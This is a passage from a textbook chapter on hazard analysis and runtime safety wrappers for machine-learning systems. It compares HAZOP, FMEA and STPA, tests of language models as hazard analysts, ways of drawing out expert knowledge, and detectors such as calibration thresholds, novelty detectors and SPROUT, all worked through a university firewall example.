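In a Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), a method common in the process industries, the group combines each flow or component with a list of guide words. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the machine learning textbook, describes it as a guided creativity technique. Applied to DNS replies, "no" leads to the port 53 failure, "more" to a flood or arrivals week, and "other than" to forged replies. "Late" suggests a firewall that inspects replies so slowly that computers time out and resend their queries, which adds to the load. A group using HAZOP would therefore have found the original hazard, perhaps faster than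 with STPA. It would be less likely to find the block that keeps coming back, because that problem comes from who has the final say over a rule. The group would find it only if somebody thought to apply the guide words to the manager's commands as well as to the traffic.

In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), the group lists the ways each part of the system can fail. Each failure gets a row in a table with its effects, possible causes, ways to detect it, recommended action and usually a severity number. For example, the firewall's model could classify harmless traffic as hostile, classify hostile traffic as harmless, or respond too late. FMEA suits machine learning well because a model will certainly make mistakes, and the group has to work out how each kind would affect the rest of the system. It is weak at finding accidents in which no part fails, such as the port 53 block or the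 rental cars on the ferry.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, and many more. They also report that people find it takes two or three orders of magnitude less time, although they admit to having little carefully collected data. The claim about time is hard to believe, because if the 300-hour factory project was typical, an older method would have needed at least 30,000 hours, or about 17 years of one person's work. Leveson and Thomas also have an interest in STPA's success. Their argument about accidents without failures is more convincing and is a good reason to choose STPA for a wrapper. A group that already knows HAZOP could reasonably start with it and then go through the control actions. *Safety* cautions that no method guarantees that a group will find every hazard.

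### Hazard lists from language models

Few developers outside fields such as aviation do this kind of analysis, largely because it takes so long. Hong and colleagues tried to make it faster and cheaper with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. They applied STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With the model's help, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50, with a person supervising how finely they were divided. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

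Some of the results were useful. The researchers say they would not have thought that the chatbot might send people to ecologically sensitive areas or onto trails in dangerous conditions. When they applied the six-way checklist to their own monitoring plan, they realised that nobody was assigned to check the dashboard regularly.

But 50 hazards is at least five times what the handbook recommends, and some would fail its tests. One of these is that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which is a missing remedy, not a dangerous state. The researchers designed controls for only three of the 50. They did not compare the list with a safety expert's, so the experiment shows that models can produce hazards with little effort but gives little evidence of how good those hazards are. The researchers warn that developers still have to judge severity and decide where to focus.

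Tests of language models against human experts have had mixed results. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for STPA on a car's emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They found it inadequate without human help, but thought it might outperform human experts with careful design. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone and found that neither used systems thinking or built on its earlier answers. A review of FMEA research, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), cites a study by Xu in which ChatGPT identified failures that human analysts had missed.

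A model's analysis can also look much better than it is, and a busy manager who skims it might well approve it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86 percent for similarity, yet only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid. The safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedures for people to follow. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) found the same gap in other engineering documents. The models' text closely resembled the experts', but a manual comparison found requirements fixed too early, unsupported estimates and too much detail.

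*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, collected 3,000 cases from workshops in which certified engineers had analysed what happens when a car accelerates unintentionally. Under the car industry's safety standard, engineers rate how often a situation arises, how badly it could hurt someone and how well the driver could avoid the harm. A fixed table then converts the three ratings into a risk level, which determines how strict the safety requirements must be.

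Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, were good at naming the people at risk but poor at assigning the risk level. The best macro-F1 score, an accuracy measure that weights rare and common categories equally, was 0.261 out of 1. Wu and colleagues call the models' accounts of the hazards plausible, but this seems generous, since the best score for getting the chain of events right was 0.20 out of 1. A short set of fixed rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt at judging whether the driver could avoid the harm.

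Asking the models to write out their reasoning made some ratings worse. Among cases that the engineers thought needed special safety requirements, the share that the models rated as needing none rose from 14.9 to 41.0 percent. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly found that five models consistently rated risks lower than cybersecurity professionals did. The professionals may have been too cautious, but a wrapper's designers would usually prefer too much caution to too little.

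All the models in these tests already have successors, so the scores may be out of date. The tests are also biased against models, because when an expert's worksheet is the answer key, a model gets no credit for a real hazard the expert overlooked. The results are fair evidence that people should check a model's ratings, but weak evidence about what models will be able to do next year.

### Can a model stand in for the expert?

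How a mixed group finds hazards depends on which knowledge the expert is there to supply. An engineer no longer needs a network manager to think of Cormack's original example, the first row of the university's table. Current language models can explain what port 53 is for and why blocking it would be disastrous, so an engineer working alone could get this general textbook knowledge in seconds.

The second and fourth rows depend on local knowledge. A model could guess that universities have busy weeks and that laboratories make backups, but somebody has to supply the fact that 8,000 students arrive here on one morning, or the name of the laboratory that sends 50 gigabytes abroad every night. An example from Wu and colleagues shows how such details go missing. The engineers described a car accelerating on a downhill road towards another vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote about a straight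 road and left out the distance. The scenario printed in the paper gives the distance but does not mention a hill, so the model dropped the distance and may never have received the detail about the hill. A better model would keep the distance, but somebody would still have to include the hill in the scenario.

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) divides safety expertise into five parts: domain knowledge, knowledge of standards, operational experience, understanding of context, and judgment. Context matters because it can change how dangerous a fault is. An unexpected robot arm movement is a low risk in a supervised factory cell, but a critical one in the home of a person with dementia who may not understand the warning signals. Siddique argues that experience, context and judgment come from years of seeing predictions succeed or fail, so giving a model more documents will not supply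 them.

This probably underestimates how much a model could learn from documents. Much of what a network manager knows is in configuration files, traffic logs and old help-desk tickets, and a model with access to them could read them all. It might notice, as the manager in the example did, that the firewall's control page depends on DNS. It would still lack the knowledge nobody wrote down, such as the workarounds operators use in place of the official procedure. Siddique accepts that it is an open question whether AI systems could come close to human experience and judgment.

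Even with better models, there would still be reasons to involve operators. The handbook leaves the decision about which losses matter to the people with a stake in the system. Technical knowledge can't settle, for example, whether a university would rather risk a data theft or a day without telephones. The network manager will also have to carry out the response, possibly in the middle of the night, and is more likely to do it well after helping to write it.

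### Who should go first

If a group uses a model, it should list the hazards itself before looking at the model's list. Otherwise, reviewers risk missing the same hazards the model missed, which Siddique calls a "competence shadow". People who start from a finished analysis tend to think in its categories. They spend their time checking what is there, because that is easier than searching for what is missing, and they doubt any hazard the model did not mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also cut the time for the whole exercise.

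A group that reads a model's list of hazards before writing its own could end up with fewer hazards than if it had not used the model. Suppose the group alone would find 70 percent of the hazards and the model 50 percent, and that their misses are independent. If they work separately and combine their lists, they find 1 − (0.3 × 0.5), or 85 percent. If reading the model's list first halves what the group finds for itself, to 35 percent, the combined total is 1 − (0.65 × 0.5), or 67.5 percent, which is less than the group would find alone.

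Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort checking the model's output, but nobody has measured whether the effect is that large. The theory as a whole rests on psychology experiments from other settings. One of them, a study of 758 consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, found that AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Still, working first and consulting the model afterwards takes almost no extra time, since the group was going to meet anyway.

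The model can then do the tedious work of going through every combination of controller, action and way of going wrong. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that creates a blank entry for each combination. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip any, as a tired group might. Across models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The paper also describes the usual faults of such tools, including citing safety standards that do not exist, writing constraints too vague to test, and keeping no record of which prompt produced which result. The software checks for several of these faults automatically, but the network manager still has to read every entry before it goes into the table, because the software cannot check facts such as whether students arrive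 in September.

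## How can experienced operators be helped to say what they know?

The network manager in the university example mentioned each important fact just when the group needed it. Real operators may not, even if they are willing to help. If asked what could go wrong, they may name the failures in the manual and the one that happened last month, but leave out the things they notice without thinking. A good trigger could depend on one of those things.

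Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, trace the problem to how skilled people decide. The fire commanders in Klein's studies rarely compared several options. They recognised a fire as a typical case of some kind, and from that they knew what to aim for, what to watch, what to expect and what to do. One commander, who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass, judged each option on its own. The commander pictured the usual harness and saw that it would not work, rejected a second piece of equipment, then thought of a ladder belt, imagined using it and went ahead.

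Klein and MacGregor find it understandable that experts struggle to explain their decisions, because experts rely so much on matching patterns. A fire commander who judges how hot a blaze is from the colour of its smoke might never mention smoke when asked for general rules.

People also overestimate how complete a list of dangers is. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a study in which hospitality managers saw a diagram of things that could go wrong at a restaurant. They thought the last category, "all other" causes, accounted for 7 percent of the risk, when it accounted for 54 percent. Warning people about this mistake does not seem to help, but asking them to add causes does. In a version that showed only half the causes, the error fell from 46 to 23 percent when managers added two of their own, and disappeared when they added six. Facilitators should therefore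 ask operators for a few more hazards even when the list looks finished.

### The critical decision method

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice and how they decide. One of them, the critical decision method, asks about a single real event instead of the work in general. Klein's team developed it with fire commanders and later used it with paramedics, tank platoon leaders and design engineers, among others. The details varied, but the basic steps are:

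1. **Choose an incident.** It should be recent, usually from the past three months, and one that a less experienced person might have handled badly. Incidents in which the expert made a mistake are also useful.
2. **Hear the whole story.** The interviewer hardly interrupts, which helps the operator to see a listener and not an interrogator.
3. **Build a timeline.** AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide to a closely related method from a US health research agency, recommends including what the person thought and perceived as well as physical events such as alarms.
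4. **Probe each decision.** The interviewer asks what the operator saw or heard, what they expected, which other actions were possible and what information they wished they had.
5. **Ask "what if".** Asking what would have happened without a particular action brings out the expectations behind it.

Choosing whom to interview is difficult. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service are imperfect guides to skill, and that the best person may be too busy or dislike talking.

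Suppose the university has been running its new firewall for a month, and an interviewer asks the network manager about a Monday morning when it went wrong. The firewall added a blocking rule at 10:02, and by 10:06 traffic had fallen by a third. A junior colleague thought the drop meant that an attack was over. At 10:09 the manager turned automatic blocking off, and at 10:12 every telephone on the help desk rang.

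The interviewer goes back to 10:09 and asks why the manager acted then. "It just felt wrong," the manager says. The interviewer asks what the manager could see and hear at that moment. The manager mentions the falling traffic and, after some thought, the silent help desk across the room. Somebody normally calls every two minutes on a Monday morning, and an attack brings more calls. The campus telephones share the network, so the silence meant the phones had probably failed too.

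The interviewer then asks "what if" questions. The manager says that if calls had kept coming, he or she would have believed the colleague and left the firewall alone. On a Sunday, the lack of calls would have meant nothing. The manager would also have liked to see how many telephones were connected to the network, but nobody had that number on a screen.

This gives the group a candidate trigger for working days: traffic falls by a third soon after a new blocking rule, and the help desk receives no calls for five minutes. The lack of calls would be a poor trigger on its own. If calls arrive at random, once every two minutes on average, the chance of none in five minutes is e^(−5/2), or about 8 percent, so software that checked every five minutes would raise about eight false alarms in an eight-hour day. The engineer then suggests counting the connected telephones directly, which is probably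 a better signal than the drop in traffic or the lack of calls.

The manager's explanation could still be wrong, because people can sincerely give a reason they only thought of afterwards. Klein and MacGregor call their analysis of decision points largely inferential. The interviewer should at least check the telephone logs to see whether the help desk was quiet. The claim that the method captures knowledge other methods miss also comes from the people who developed it.

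Good records make such checks easier. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review individual AI failures much as surgeons review deaths and complications. Ordinary safety reports often omit the model's version, its inputs and outputs, and what the user saw on screen, all of which an interviewer would want.

### The premortem

A new system has no incidents of its own to discuss, so the group can use incidents from other systems. *RiskLens* (2026) describes Farsight, a software tool that finds incident reports relevant to the application a developer is working on. The group can also imagine a failure, as in a premortem.

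*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise in which the leader, once everyone knows the plan, announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, especially the impolitic ones. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein (2003), in *The Pre-Mortem*, allows about an hour for the exercise, but McDermott (2023), who uses it at the research organisation MITRE, thinks half an hour can be enough.

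A premortem gives people permission to criticise. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military planners. During the premortem, someone who had stayed silent through a long kickoff meeting said that the program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already created a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

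People may also speak more frankly if they know that a repair stage will follow. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) reports that groups in a pilot workshop on governing AI discussed misuse more candidly when the organisers had told them at the start that they would work on fixes later. A facilitator could let participants know this by showing them the empty trigger-response table before the premortem.

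### The 30 percent figure

Klein wrote in a 2007 article that imagining an event has already happened improves the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", citing a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the study does not support the word "correctly". People gave about 30 percent more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly occurred, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. The study also came before the premortem, so it tested the idea behind the technique and not the group exercise.

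In later experiments, premortems also made people less confident in a plan. Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a drop in confidence when 53 students reviewed a university's response to a security breach. But lower confidence is useful only if people were too confident in the plan, and neither result shows that the students found the right problems.

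The best evidence on quality comes from Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a study of 101 experienced managers and engineers. According to Collins, teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Expert judges, who did not know which technique each team had used, found that premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams were also better at predicting the surprises that had occurred in the real project the exercise was based on.

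Brainstorming may be a weak comparison for the premortem. *Improving Planning*, a 2017 thesis by Peabody, compared the premortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. It found no significant difference in how many reasons and solutions the 72 participants produced, so other ways of imagining failure may work about as well. Peabody also tested 52 army cadets on field exercises. Teams committed fewer fouls and were less fixated when they used a premortem than when they used the standard military review, and they took no longer to plan. This is one of the few results on what people did after a premortem.

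*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports that, across four studies with 2,345 people, those who imagined failing tended to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were also no more likely to take action to improve their results. Most participants were working alone on sports predictions or personal health goals, so the effect may be weaker in a team of professionals. A firewall team might still blame the attackers, so the facilitator could ask everyone to include at least one cause they could have prevented themselves.

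A premortem takes little effort and is worth doing, but the group should not treat the resulting list as complete. It probably works best before a more systematic method such as STPA, when people still have fresh ideas and the design is easy to change.

### Adding exceptions one at a time

Experts who struggle to state a general rule can often say why a particular answer is wrong. Around 1990, Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney used this observation to develop a technique called ripple-down rules, after they had trouble maintaining a program that interpreted thyroid tests.

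Whenever the program makes a mistake, it shows the expert the new case next to the old case that led to the faulty rule. The expert picks out a difference between them, and the program adds it as an exception to that rule only. Other rules stay the same, and the old case still gets its old answer. After two corrections, part of the firewall's rulebook might look like this:

- If an address sends ten times its usual traffic, block it.
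  - Exception: if the traffic consists of DNS replies that campus machines asked for, let it through.
    - Exception: if one machine made nearly all the requests, ask the network manager, because a thief may be hiding stolen data in them.

The network manager never has to write the whole rulebook or predict how a change will affect the rest of it. But the manager may have to add the same exception to several rules, and the rulebook can become hard to read. More seriously, the program improves only after somebody notices a mistake, which is too late if the mistake is a fatal drug dose. The engineer should therefore replay recorded or simulated cases before the system goes live, so that the expert can correct mistakes while they are still harmless.

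### Teaching the model or overruling it

Developers can also feed experts' rules back into a model. Nikitin and Kaski (2021), in *Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation*, got the idea while working with a telecom company, where they were surprised to find that maintenance experts could state their rules of thumb and that the rules improved the model. In their method, an expert who sees a wrong prediction writes a simple rule that would have given the right answer. The program then combines two scores:

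combined score = α × (model's score) + (1 − α) × (rules' score)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the program relies on the model. A rule can count for more in cases similar to the one that prompted it.

Nikitin and Kaski tested this on data unlike the model's training data. In one study, ten people wrote rules for sorting artificial data that the model always got wrong, and accuracy rose from 0 to 99.8 percent. Those with more experience of the data wrote simple, precise rules, while beginners wrote complicated ones and kept changing them. In another study, a model trained on film reviews judged whether reviews of other products, such as groceries and jewellery, were positive. Ten people wrote 281 rules, which improved accuracy for most types of product. These are small studies of easy tasks, and participants in the second, unlike an operator during an outage, could see the right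 answer as they wrote each rule.

A safety constraint also shouldn't be part of a combined score, because the model's score can outweigh the expert's. Suppose α is 0.85, which worked well in the review study. The firewall's model gives a burst of DNS traffic a score of 0.99 for being hostile, and the manager's rule gives it 0. The combined score is (0.85 × 0.99) + (0.15 × 0), or about 0.84, so the firewall would probably still block the traffic. The engineer can use the manager's rules to improve the model, but any rule that must always hold should stay outside the model, in the wrapper.

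Experts can help write such outside checks without knowing much about the model. Stanford researchers use the term "model assertions" for short programs that flag suspicious outputs, such as a car that vanishes from one frame of a video and reappears in the next. Anyone who knows about cars can suggest that check, and an engineer can turn it into code. A network manager might suggest flagging any hour in which the firewall blocks more addresses than the staff used to block in a month.

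### When experts disagree

Two experts who look at the same mistake may want different rules. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Disagreement can be hard to see in a meeting because, as Klein and MacGregor note, experts may be unwilling to contradict each other for professional reasons. The facilitator should therefore collect each expert's judgment privately before the discussion.

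An article in MIT Sloan Management Review describes a test of part of this approach with 83 managers. Each privately gave a low and a high estimate for ten quantities, aiming to be 90 percent sure that the truth lay in between. Their ranges missed the truth 72 percent of the time, rather than the intended 10 percent. Discussion in groups of three or four helped, but the groups were still far too confident, and their ranges missed 56 percent of the time. When the managers could then revise their private ranges, the miss rate rose to 62 percent. The article recommends sharing the private estimates, debating them, then collecting and averaging a second round.

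Averaging estimates too early can hide a hazard that only one person knows about. Suppose the group is estimating how long the campus can safely go without DNS. The engineer says 40 minutes, the help desk says 30, and the network manager says 2, because the emergency telephones will stop working by then. The average is 24 minutes, which would leave the campus without emergency telephones for 22 minutes. The people with the highest and lowest estimates should explain their reasons before anyone calculates an average.

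A test can settle some disputes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests that decision-makers write down a prediction, and how confident they are in it, before they see the results of each deliberate attack on a system. The manager and the engineer could do this before replaying the traffic from arrivals week, so that neither can later claim to have expected the result. The paper also proposes that a domain expert secretly prepare some changes, such as halving the number of people available to supervise the system, and ask the others to predict how the hazards will shift. The engineer's predictions would show how much the engineer has learned from the manager.

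Other disputes are about which loss matters more, and no test can settle those. Somebody with the authority to accept the risk has to decide, and the group should keep the losing argument on file. For a dispute over what the firewall should do when nobody answers the telephone, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | If nobody answers within two minutes, should the firewall block a suspected DNS flood? |
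| Network manager's view | No. Slow it down, because a block would cut off the whole campus. |
| Security officer's view | Yes. Even a slower flood could crash the DNS servers for hours. |
| Evidence that could settle it | A weekend test of how much traffic the servers can handle |
| Response until then | Slow the traffic down. |
| Decided by | Head of IT |
| Next review | 1 November, or after the first real flood if that comes sooner |

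### The cost of caution

Choosing the more cautious view doesn't settle this dispute, because the security officer thinks blocking the traffic is cautious and the network manager thinks allowing it is. A more useful question is which mistake would do more harm and be harder to undo.

A rough calculation can show whether the disagreement matters. Suppose holding a blocking rule and calling the manager takes half an hour of staff time, and a wrong block causes 500 hours of lost work. The call is worth making if the chance of a wrong block is more than 0.5/500, or 1 in 1,000. If the engineer puts the chance at 1 in 200 and the manager at 1 in 10, they differ by a factor of 20, but both estimates are above 1 in 1,000, so both should want the call.

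If the engineer's estimate is 1 in 5,000, the better choice depends on who is right. Calling when the engineer is right wastes an average of 0.4 hours, while failing to call when the manager is right loses an average of 49.5 hours. The group should therefore call unless it is more than 99 percent sure that the engineer is right. Caution is easy to justify here because a telephone call takes little time. It would be much harder to justify if it meant shutting down an emergency department's computer system.

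If any one expert can stop an action, many harmless actions will be stopped. Suppose five experts each object to a harmless action 10 percent of the time and overlook a dangerous one 20 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If one objection is enough, they will stop 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent, of harmless actions and miss only 0.03 percent of dangerous ones. Requiring two objections cuts the unnecessary stops to 8 percent but raises the missed dangers to 0.7 percent. Colleagues who trained together will overlook some of the same dangers, so they would probably miss more than these figures suggest under either rule. A sensible compromise might be for one objection to trigger a less disruptive response, such as extra logging, and for the wrapper to interrupt work only after two.

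## How does the software recognise the situations the group has named?

The university's trigger-response table lists visible evidence for each unusual situation, such as a blocking rule that covers port 53 or many new devices appearing at once. An engineer has to turn that evidence into a detector, which is software that checks whether a trigger has fired. The best kind of detector depends on how precisely anyone can describe the situation beforehand.

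| Situation | Detector | What the expert supplies | What the engineer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firewall wants to block DNS replies. | Written rule | The condition and its exceptions | Code and a reliable measurement |
| The model cannot tell a backup from a theft. | Confidence threshold | Correct answers for past cases | A calibrated score |
| Traffic is unlike anything in the training data. | Novelty detector | The ways in which traffic can change | Examples that vary in those ways |
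| Power returns after a cut and every device reconnects at once. | Outside signal | The knowledge that power cuts matter, and who reports them | A data feed and a check that it still works |
| A thief sends out a little data every night. | Memory across time | The period over which harm builds up | Stored totals for each machine |

### Written rules

A rule suits any condition that people can state and software can measure. Ordinary code compares the measurement with a limit, and engineers can check that code thoroughly. Experts are most useful for identifying exceptions. For instance, some newer software sends encrypted DNS requests over port 443, so a rule that protects only port 53 would leave that software's users cut off.

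Rules can also restrict a model to its operational design domain, which is the set of places, times, weather and other conditions engineers designed the system for. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation, but a team can set boundaries. Dario and colleagues did this for their aircraft landing system by limiting the plane's distance from the runway, its angle of approach and its tilt. A plane can measure all three with GPS and motion sensors, without relying on the camera.

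Rules miss errors that happen inside the limits. The runway model made mistakes on 20.2 percent of 2,212 test images, and the limits removed less than a quarter of those mistakes. They also rejected 15.9 percent of the test images even though the model had read them correctly.

A rule is also only as reliable as the measurements it depends on. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. GPS can confirm that the car is on a motorway, but the car may need a trained vision model to detect fog, and that model will also make mistakes.

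### Confidence thresholds and calibration

When no one can write a rule for recognising a situation, the wrapper can use the model's confidence score instead, for example by referring any decision that scores below 0.9 to a person. This works only if the scores are calibrated.

Suppose the network manager reviews 1,000 of the firewall's past decisions and marks each one right or wrong. The model gave 600 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 480 of those were right. It gave the other 400 a confidence of 0.70, and 280 of those were right. The 0.70 score is calibrated, because the model was right 70 percent of the time, but the 0.95 score is overconfident, because the model was right only 80 percent of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, all 600 high-scoring decisions would take effect without a human check. The group would expect 5 percent of them, or 30, to be wrong, but 120 were.

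The engineer can correct this by replacing 0.95 with 0.80 wherever it appears. The wrapper would then send all 600 decisions to a person, which reflects the software's reliability more accurately but creates a lot more work. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how many questions the staff can answer.

According to the National Academies, calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely resemble what the system will meet after launch. Decisions from a quiet August, for example, would be poor calibration data for the week when students arrive. The resemblance matters because, as *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) explains, an estimate of uncertainty is itself an output of the model, so it can be accurate on familiar data and wrong on new data.

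### Confident and wrong

A very simple model shows how this happens. Suppose the firewall turns the number of DNS packets per second, r, into a probability that the traffic is hostile:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − 500)/100))

In the training data, normal traffic ran at about 200 packets per second and attacks at about 800. The formula separates them well, giving a 5 percent probability of an attack at 200 and 95 percent at 800. On the morning the students arrive, the rate reaches 3,000. The training data included no such rate, so a sensible answer would be "don't know". But the formula gives a probability only about one part in 70 billion below 1. The further the rate rises above those in the training data, the more confident the model's prediction becomes.

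Large neural networks can do the same. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the example of a model trained only to tell cats from dogs. When shown an aeroplane, the model has to divide its probability between "cat" and "dog", and it may strongly favour one if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates the two. Low confidence means that the model can't decide between the classes it was trained on, which is different from the input belonging to none of them.

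Li and colleagues tested 14 image models, setting each threshold so that it accepted 95 percent of familiar images. On average, detectors based on confidence also accepted more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones. These detectors also mistook some familiar images for unfamiliar ones. The models had trained on many photographs showing several objects, but they assigned such photographs low confidence because more than one answer was reasonable.

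### Novelty detectors

A novelty detector checks whether the input resembles the training data, without using the model's answer. The simplest kind measures a few properties of the input. Dario and colleagues recorded the brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges in every training image, then rejected any new image with an extreme value for one of them. Other detectors use the model's internal representation of the input, which may leave out what is new, as the example of the vehicle's colour showed. When Li and colleagues trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a detector of this kind could hardly distinguish dogs from those three classes. It scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

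One remedy is to teach the model an extra category, "anything else", which works when somebody can predict roughly what the surprises will look like. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The model correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, because they look like cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice.

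The National Academies describe a paradox in collecting novel examples: once engineers have them, they usually want to train on them, and then the examples are no longer novel. But a domain expert can still help the team list the ways the world is likely to vary and create test data for each. A network manager might list the number of devices, the time of day, the mix of services and the countries that traffic comes from.

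Novelty detectors also raise alarms about inputs that the model can handle. In a second test, Dario and colleagues damaged their images artificially. With the heaviest fog, the detector rejected 95 percent of the images, although the model still read 71 percent of them correctly. With moderate blur, the detector rejected every image.

They also tried a third monitor, which compares the model's internal values with those it produced when it was right. On undamaged images, this monitor removed almost as many errors as the others and raised less than half as many false alarms. On images with heavy random noise, it caught fewer than 6 percent of the model's errors, probably because the noise disrupted the monitor as well as the model.

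Together, the three monitors cut the runway errors from 20.2 to 10.5 percent of images, but they also rejected nearly two in five of the images that the model had read correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that this is not good enough for a safety-critical system.

### Outside signals

Some situations are hard to recognise without information from outside the system. When power returns after a cut, every computer in a building starts up within a few minutes and sends DNS requests, which the firewall may mistake for a flood. A feed of power cuts from the electricity company could show whether an outage explains the requests, and its errors would be independent of the model's. The network manager has to think of the feed and know which power lines serve the campus. The engineer can then make the wrapper hold back any new blocking rule for the first ten minutes after power returns.

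The feed can fail unnoticed, because a broken feed looks just like a day without power cuts. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues describe in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* how railway components keep sending each other "I am alive" messages, and a component that misses several in a row counts as faulty. The engineer could likewise ask for a message every minute and treat a long silence as a separate trigger. The feed should also work without DNS, or it will stop when the firewall blocks port 53, which is when the manager most needs to know whether a power cut is to blame.

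### Fail-controlled classifiers and SPROUT

No single detector does very well in these tests, so several designs combine detectors. Zoppi and colleagues assume that a wrong answer is often worse than no answer. Their fail-controlled classifier withholds any output it flags as possibly wrong, and the rest of the system then does something safer, such as braking or asking a person. Two percentages measure how close the classifier comes to the ideal of withholding every error and nothing else: the share of errors it withholds, and the share of withheld outputs that were errors.

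One of their tests suits the firewall example. They trained models to recognise attacks in network traffic but left some kinds of attack out of the training data. One model, a random forest, made errors on 12.33 percent of the test data. A wrapper that checked both the input and the model's confidence reduced this to 2.25 percent by withholding 82 percent of the errors. In total it withheld 24 percent of all outputs, and only 41 percent of those were errors.

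The test also shows why an engineer cannot pick a confidence threshold without looking at the model. A threshold of 0.8 only reduced the random forest's error rate from 12.33 to 12.31 percent. The same threshold cut the error rate of logistic regression, a simpler model, from 24.47 to 1.70 percent, but withheld 62 percent of the outputs. Good results on one system are also weak evidence about another. On data from a different control system, checking the input alone removed 99 percent of the random forest's errors and withheld almost no correct outputs.

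SPROUT, from the same group, is a more elaborate wrapper. The name stands for "Safety wraPper thROugh ensembles of UncertainTy measures". It needs no access to the inside of the model and works in two stages. In the first, it calculates up to nine measures of uncertainty:

- Some examine the input, for example by checking whether its values fall within the usual ranges.
- Some examine the output, such as the model's highest probability and how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible answers.
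- Some ask other models the same question and measure how far they agree.
- One finds the most similar training examples and checks whether the model gives them the same answer.

In the second stage, another small model uses these numbers to accept or reject the output. The researchers trained it on more than 13 million decisions that nine kinds of model had made on 26 data sets, with each decision labelled right or wrong. They then tested it on data sets they had not used in training.

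SPROUT did best on one set of network attack data, where logistic regression made errors 22.63 percent of the time. SPROUT rejected 22.64 percent of the model's outputs, including every error, so it rejected almost no correct ones. On photographs of food, it cut one model's errors from 16.69 to 3.28 percent. But it made little difference on photographs of flowers and faces, and on another set of network data many of its rejections were unnecessary. SPROUT also makes each decision take four to five times as long, which could matter for a firewall.

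By the researchers' measure of importance, agreement with other models accounted for 87 percent of SPROUT's decisions on tables of data. The model's own probabilities accounted for only 6 percent, which fits Li and colleagues' doubts about confidence. The reliance on agreement may also explain the near-perfect result for logistic regression, a simple method that SPROUT compared with stronger ones. If the stronger models were right whenever logistic regression was wrong, the engineer might do better to use one of them instead.

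Agreement between models is less reassuring when they were all trained on the same data, because they tend to miss the same cases. Li and colleagues found that comparing several versions of a model becomes less useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs as the amount of familiar training data grows, because the versions come to agree about everything.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, has developed a wrapper that a domain expert can read. It builds on a division of uncertainty into three sources, which *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) describes. A model may be wrong because of its own limits, because the input is of poor quality, or because somebody is using it outside the scope for which its developers trained and tested it. The wrapper works like this:

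1. Experts and engineers list the things that make an input difficult, such as rain or darkness for a camera.
2. A decision tree, which is a series of simple questions, uses these factors to sort past cases into groups with similar error rates.
3. Engineers count the model's errors in each group on fresh data and calculate a cautious upper limit for the error rate.
4. For each new input, the wrapper follows the questions to a group and reports that group's limit.
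5. A separate check estimates the chance that the model is outside its intended scope, for example by comparing a car's GPS position with the borders of Germany.

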